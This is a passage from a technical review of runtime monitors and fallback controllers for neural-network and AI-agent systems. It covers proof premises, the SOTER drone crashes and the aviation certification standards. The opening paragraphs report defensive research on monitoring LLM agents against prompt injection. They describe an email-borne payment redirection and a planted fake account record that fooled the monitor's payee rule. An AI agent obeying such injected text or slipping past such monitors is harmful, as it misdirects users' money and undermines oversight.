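The false alarms arose because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rule "sending money requires an earlier approval" flags every transfer. A simple list of risky actions would have worked just as well. The monitor, MonPoly, was not at fault. On the STAC attacks, it gave the same result as the verified monitor VeriMon and another independent tool. None of the recordings contained timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own examples to test rules with time limits.

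More specific rules worked better when the recordings contained the data they needed. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval requirement with the rule that an agent may pay only someone who already appears in the account's records. In one legitimate run, the agent paid a supplier listed among past transactions. In an attack with the same three tool calls, the money went to an account number that appeared only in the text of an email. The new rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of benign runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks. There were only 25 benign runs, but false alarms also fell in a larger set of 700 from many models.

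An attacker who knew about this rule could defeat it. When the researchers planted one line of text formatted like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, the planted line failed in every run, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

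Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. But extra fields alone would not supply the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents must ask before changing records, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an explicit approval before the change.

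## Judging what a successful proof guarantees

If a theorem prover has accepted the repaired switching rule and engineers have checked the monitor's code against it, they have proved that nothing the network does can take the braking vehicle past 100 m, provided that certain premises are true. The premises are as follows.

- The vehicle starts at rest at 0 m, or in another state from which it can stop in time.
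- The monitor reads the position and speed exactly.
- The vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² when it receives those commands.
- The monitor decides at least once a second, and its decisions take effect at once.
- Every command passes through the monitor on its way to the motor and the brakes.
- The installed program computes the proved rule, without compiler or rounding errors that change its decisions.

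If any premise is false, the proof guarantees nothing. The vehicle may still stop in time, but only if it happens to have distance to spare.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't show that the network drives well. Without a monitor, the first highway network that Prebet and colleagues tested crashed in almost every simulation, yet their safety proof applied to it as fully as to the better network they trained later.

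The proof also doesn't show that the vehicle gets anywhere. A monitor that rejects all acceleration keeps the vehicle at 0 m forever. The claim "x is at most 100" is true of this monitor too, and is easier to prove because only the braking case remains.

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes ruling out such useless systems by specifying two sets of behaviours instead of one:

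L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

L_max contains the behaviours the system is allowed to show, L_system those it can show, and L_min those it must be able to show. A safety proof establishes that L_system ⊆ L_max, but not that L_min ⊆ L_system. For the braking vehicle, L_min could contain a run that reaches 95 m. In dL, this requirement is ⟨(Ctrl; Plant)*⟩ x ≥ 95, which means that at least one run gets that far. The repaired monitor meets the requirement because it lets the vehicle stop at 96 m, but the monitor that always brakes does not meet it.

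Even this requirement is weak, because a network that never proposes acceleration will never produce the run. Gopinath notes that guaranteeing eventual completion needs further conditions on progress and on the environment. One of those conditions would have to concern the network, which is the difficulty the monitor was meant to avoid. Engineers can usually measure task completion by testing. If a delivery robot fails to arrive in 2% of trials, the failures cost money but hurt nobody. Where stopping is dangerous, for example on a level crossing, the safety property should cover it.

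A monitor can also protect a system's ability to complete its task, to some extent. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time filters check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework checks whether a high-level command leaves the mission feasible, meaning that the car can still complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

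Finally, the proof covers only the hazard that the property describes. If a person steps onto the track at 70 m while the vehicle is passing 64 m at 16 m/s, the vehicle will hit them and still stop at 96 m, as proved. Every other hazard needs its own property, and often its own sensor and fallback.

### Testing the premises with numbers

The effect of a false premise is easy to calculate for the run in which the network always proposes acceleration. At second 7, the vehicle is at 49 m and moving at 14 m/s. The monitor accepts one more second of acceleration and refuses the next, and the vehicle stops at 96 m with 4 m to spare. Small errors therefore do no harm in this run, but larger ones do.

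| False premise | Where the vehicle stops | Remedy in the rule | Last position where the monitor accepts acceleration at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 m | None | 53 m |
| The true values are 51 m and 14.5 m/s, but the sensors report 49 m and 14 m/s | 100.53 m | Add the largest possible error to each reading | 48.5 m |
| The brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 106.7 m | Use 3 m/s² | 42.3 m |
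| The next check comes after 1.5 s instead of 1 s | 108.4 m | Use 1.5 s | 40.6 m |

In the second row, the vehicle is actually at 66.5 m and moving at 16.5 m/s after the one second of acceleration that the monitor accepted. It needs another 16.5²/8 = 34.03 m to stop. In the last row, it accelerates for half a second longer than the monitor's check allowed for, so it is at 72.25 m and moving at 17 m/s when it starts to brake.

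The last column gives the price of each remedy. A monitor that allows for late checks refuses acceleration 12.4 m earlier than the original, even on days when every check is on time. An engineer who applies all three remedies together gets the rule

(x + 2) + 1.5(v + 0.5) + 2.25 + (v + 3.5)²/6 ≤ 100.

At 14 m/s, this monitor accepts acceleration only up to 23 m. The combined loss of 30 m is slightly more than the sum of the separate losses, because a higher speed adds more stopping distance when the brakes are weak. For a vehicle that starts from rest at 0 m, the loss is smaller than these figures suggest. It reaches 14 m/s instead of 16 m/s before the monitor intervenes, and it can no longer creep forward once it stands at about 93 m or beyond, instead of 98.5 m.

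Engineers can also improve the equipment instead of relying on caution. A more accurate sensor reduces the first margin, and regular brake tests can justify the original value of 4 m/s². A model monitor is less help with weak brakes, because it detects them only once the vehicle is braking. For late checks, engineers can fit a timer that applies the brakes when a permission to accelerate is more than a second old. The vehicle then stops at 96 m even if the monitor's computer hangs. However, the timer causes brief, needless braking whenever a check is late, and it is one more part that has to work.

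The three premises differ in how much error they can tolerate. In this run, a position error of 4 m or brakes 11% weaker than assumed would use up the spare distance, and so would a delay of only 0.17 seconds.

### SOTER and the fallback that came too late

A proved design has failed in practice because of late action. Desai and colleagues (2019) tested SOTER, the framework whose monitors look two cycles ahead, on a drone that patrols a city. They assumed that all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the drone's estimates of its own state were accurate within known bounds.

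The drone had three monitors, each with its own fallback controller. One checked the planned route, because the researchers had put bugs into the route planner. Another watched for collisions while an off-the-shelf autopilot followed the route. The third watched the battery, and its rule resembles the braking rule with charge in place of distance. It ordered a landing when

current charge − largest possible use in two cycles < charge needed to land from the greatest height.

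By the framework's theorem, each monitor keeps its own property true, both alone and when running with the others, provided no two of them control the same output. Desai and colleagues leave open the harder case in which one fallback works only if another part of the drone also switches to its fallback.

SOTER also requires each fallback to bring the drone, within a finite time, to a state where the main controller can safely take over again. The safety theorem does not need this condition, which is meant to let the drone get its work done and seems to have been effective. On a course of four points, the autopilot alone took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles, and the fallback alone took 24 seconds. With the monitor switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds.

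The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,505 km. The main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. Each crash happened because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough for the drone to recover, even though the monitor had ordered the switch.

The theorem was correct, but it assumes that the fallback runs at least once in every monitoring period, and the operating system's timers did not ensure this. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but they left that to future work. The system they simulated crashed about once every three hours, and in roughly a quarter to a third of the dangerous situations it met, so their conclusion that SOTER ensures safety without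 sacrificing performance is hard to accept for that system.

Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues had already made timing one of the four main questions in their 2013 study for the US Air Force, *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*. A monitor uses processor time and adds messages to the system's data connections, so it can disturb the schedule that its own proof relies on.

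### Evidence from aircraft

Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, has the best record in real service. The US Air Force fitted it to its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and it reached the F-35 in late 2019. NASA credited it with saving nine lives by about 2020. The unverified controller here is the pilot, so the record shows that a monitor can take over from an unreliable controller in a real aircraft. It is weak evidence about neural networks, which may fail far more often than pilots do, and the number of lives saved does not measure how often the system failed to act.

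Later tests are encouraging but small. Ancel (2024) analyses two representative drone flights from a NASA test programme. The drone met several hazards on each flight, some in sequence and some at once, and each time the onboard system dealt with them and the drone flew on. Two flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) gives implementation details for two systems that contain deep learning, which are useful to engineers who want to build one but don't replace a long operating record.

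### Is the monitor really easier to verify?

The approach depends on the monitor and the fallback controller being easier to verify than the network. Cofer listed this dependence as a potential problem in 2020, and it is the most serious objection.

The braking vehicle avoids the problem because its property involves only position and speed. If the property were instead that the vehicle never hits a person, the monitor would need to know where people are. Engineers use neural networks for this because nobody can write reliable rules for recognizing a person in an image. A monitor that uses the same network as the controller will miss the same pedestrians, and if it uses a second network, somebody has to verify that one. The proof of the switching rule is still valid, but its premise about the readings is now the hard part to establish.

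Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that, in systems built on large language and vision models, a monitor's verdict is only as reliable as the description of the world it receives, and errors can enter when software turns images into objects and relations. They add that a monitor can't check every property that engineers can prove. Some properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, and others take too long to compute while the system runs.

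The fallback controller can be just as difficult. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the fallback must work safely wherever the network operates. They also require the monitor and fallback to meet the assurance level of the network's job. If a failure in that job could destroy the aircraft, both need the most demanding level of development and checking.

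Many useful properties can be monitored with simple sensors. A wheel sensor can show how far a vehicle is from the end of a track, and a satellite receiver can show whether a drone is inside its geofence. Cofer distinguishes monitors that check a network's inputs, internal values or outputs from monitors that check the state of the whole system, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. A monitor that checks the system's state doesn't have to judge whether the network is working properly.

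The Collins taxiing aircraft is a good test of this reply, because one network needed four monitors. Several simple programs can still be easier to verify than one network. The three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position are conventional programs, and engineers can trace each line to a requirement. The fourth only helps decide when to return to normal, and the other three keep running afterwards.

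Engineers can sometimes replace a hard property with a simpler, stricter one. Instead of "never hit a person", a monitor could enforce "never drive too fast to stop before the nearest solid object". A range sensor can measure the distance to an object without recognizing what it is. The vehicle will also stop for cardboard boxes, and the sensor may miss something small or low. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex architecture to perception and lets the safety and learned components cooperate more closely than earlier designs did.

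The objection therefore holds for properties that require recognition and have no simple substitute, such as obeying a police officer's hand signals. For those, a proved switching rule adds little until somebody can bound the perception system's errors. The objection doesn't hold for track ends, geofences, speed limits and battery charge, which are good properties to start with.

### What the aviation standards ask for

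Aviation has the most developed rules for this kind of system, but neural networks fit badly into the older ones. Cofer explains that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, and nobody can trace a network's weights to a requirement.

The standard written for monitors is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. ASTM lists it as active. It replaced the 2017 edition that the Collins designs followed, and is mainly for drones. Designers must determine the system's coverage, which is

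(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each F is the set of states that one fallback can handle, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. The aircraft may rely on the system only in states that are in at least one F and at least one M. For the braking vehicle, 90 m at 20 m/s is not covered because no fallback can stop it in time, however good the monitor is.

ASTM also requires designers to quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A designer who had done this for the SOTER drone would have had to address the late fallback before flying. The system must also detect and handle failures of its own parts, and check its inputs against each other using known laws of behaviour. For example, if a vehicle moving at 14 m/s appears to jump from 49 m to 80 m in one second, at least one reading is wrong.

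The standard recommends but doesn't require that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function. It also doesn't require a formal proof, and designers may verify their requirements by any acceptable engineering practice.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives NASA's preliminary recommendations. The monitor and fallback should be simpler to specify and validate than the function they guard, and as independent of it as possible. Engineers should state the safety properties precisely, if possible in a formal logic. They should also check that the conditions assumed during design match the real ones, and verify that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. The recommendations do not cover mission performance.

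Brat and Pai hold that a network's developers keep all their usual obligations even when a monitor is used, because hazards can arise from how the parts interact. ASTM, by contrast, presents a monitor as a possible alternative to the usual assurance of the complex function.

The SOTER figures support this even when the proof holds for any network. A better network makes the system rely less often on premises that may be false. The crash rate is the rate of dangerous situations multiplied by the share in which the fallback fails. If the main controllers had caused a tenth as many dangerous situations, the drone would have crashed about once in 30 hours instead of once in three, even with the same unreliable scheduling.

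The relevant document for the proof itself is DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). It sets out how the objectives of DO-178C change when developers use formal methods, so that a proof can count as evidence for certification. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, recognizes it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and the FAA also lists it. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, people expected companies to need more guidance than the supplement provides, so NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. Because DO-333 concerns software, it can help show that a monitor computes the right rule, but not that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² of deceleration.

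A standard for the networks themselves is nearly finished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, and their document will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. As of December 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

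The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. Networks that learn from rewards, such as the one Mandal and colleagues trained to dock a spacecraft, are left for a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of these networks' requirements in June 2027.

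Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that guidance for aviation, space and nuclear power is converging on an independent check of whatever a learned component proposes. They work for a company that builds such a system, and they acknowledge that their sources, which range from research papers to proposed rules, do not form a single certification regime. Still, the documents above broadly support their claim about aviation.

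### Questions for a reviewer

Someone approving a monitored system can turn these requirements into questions. A good answer to most of them includes a number or the name of a test.

| Question | A possible answer for the braking vehicle | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards does the property cover, and where did it come from? | It covers passing 100 m, but not people on the track | Brat and Pai |
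| In which states do both the monitor and the fallback work? | Wherever the vehicle can stop before 100 m and the position sensor works | ASTM |
| What is the longest time from a sensor reading to full braking? | 1.2 s, measured under full processor load | ASTM |
| How does the system detect a wrong reading? | It compares the wheel sensor with a second sensor | ASTM, Brat and Pai |
| Can one fault disable both the network and the monitor? | No, because they have separate processors and power supplies | Brat and Pai |
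| What happens if the monitor itself fails? | A timer applies the brakes | ASTM |
| Do real conditions match the assumed ones? | The brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² on a wet track, so the rule uses 3 | Brat and Pai |
| How often does the monitor intervene needlessly? | Once in 200 test runs | ASTM |
| What evidence shows that the code computes the proved rule? | A proof that compares the code with its specification | RTCA |

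It also helps to ask how often the system completes its task with the monitor switched on, because a monitor can keep a system safe by stopping it from acting. Another useful question is how far each premise can be wrong before the vehicle passes the limit. A team that proved the rule with symbols instead of fixed numbers can answer this in minutes by substituting other values, as in the table of false premises. The team can also use the answer to decide where to spend its testing budget. For the braking vehicle, that means measuring the delay before buying a better position sensor.
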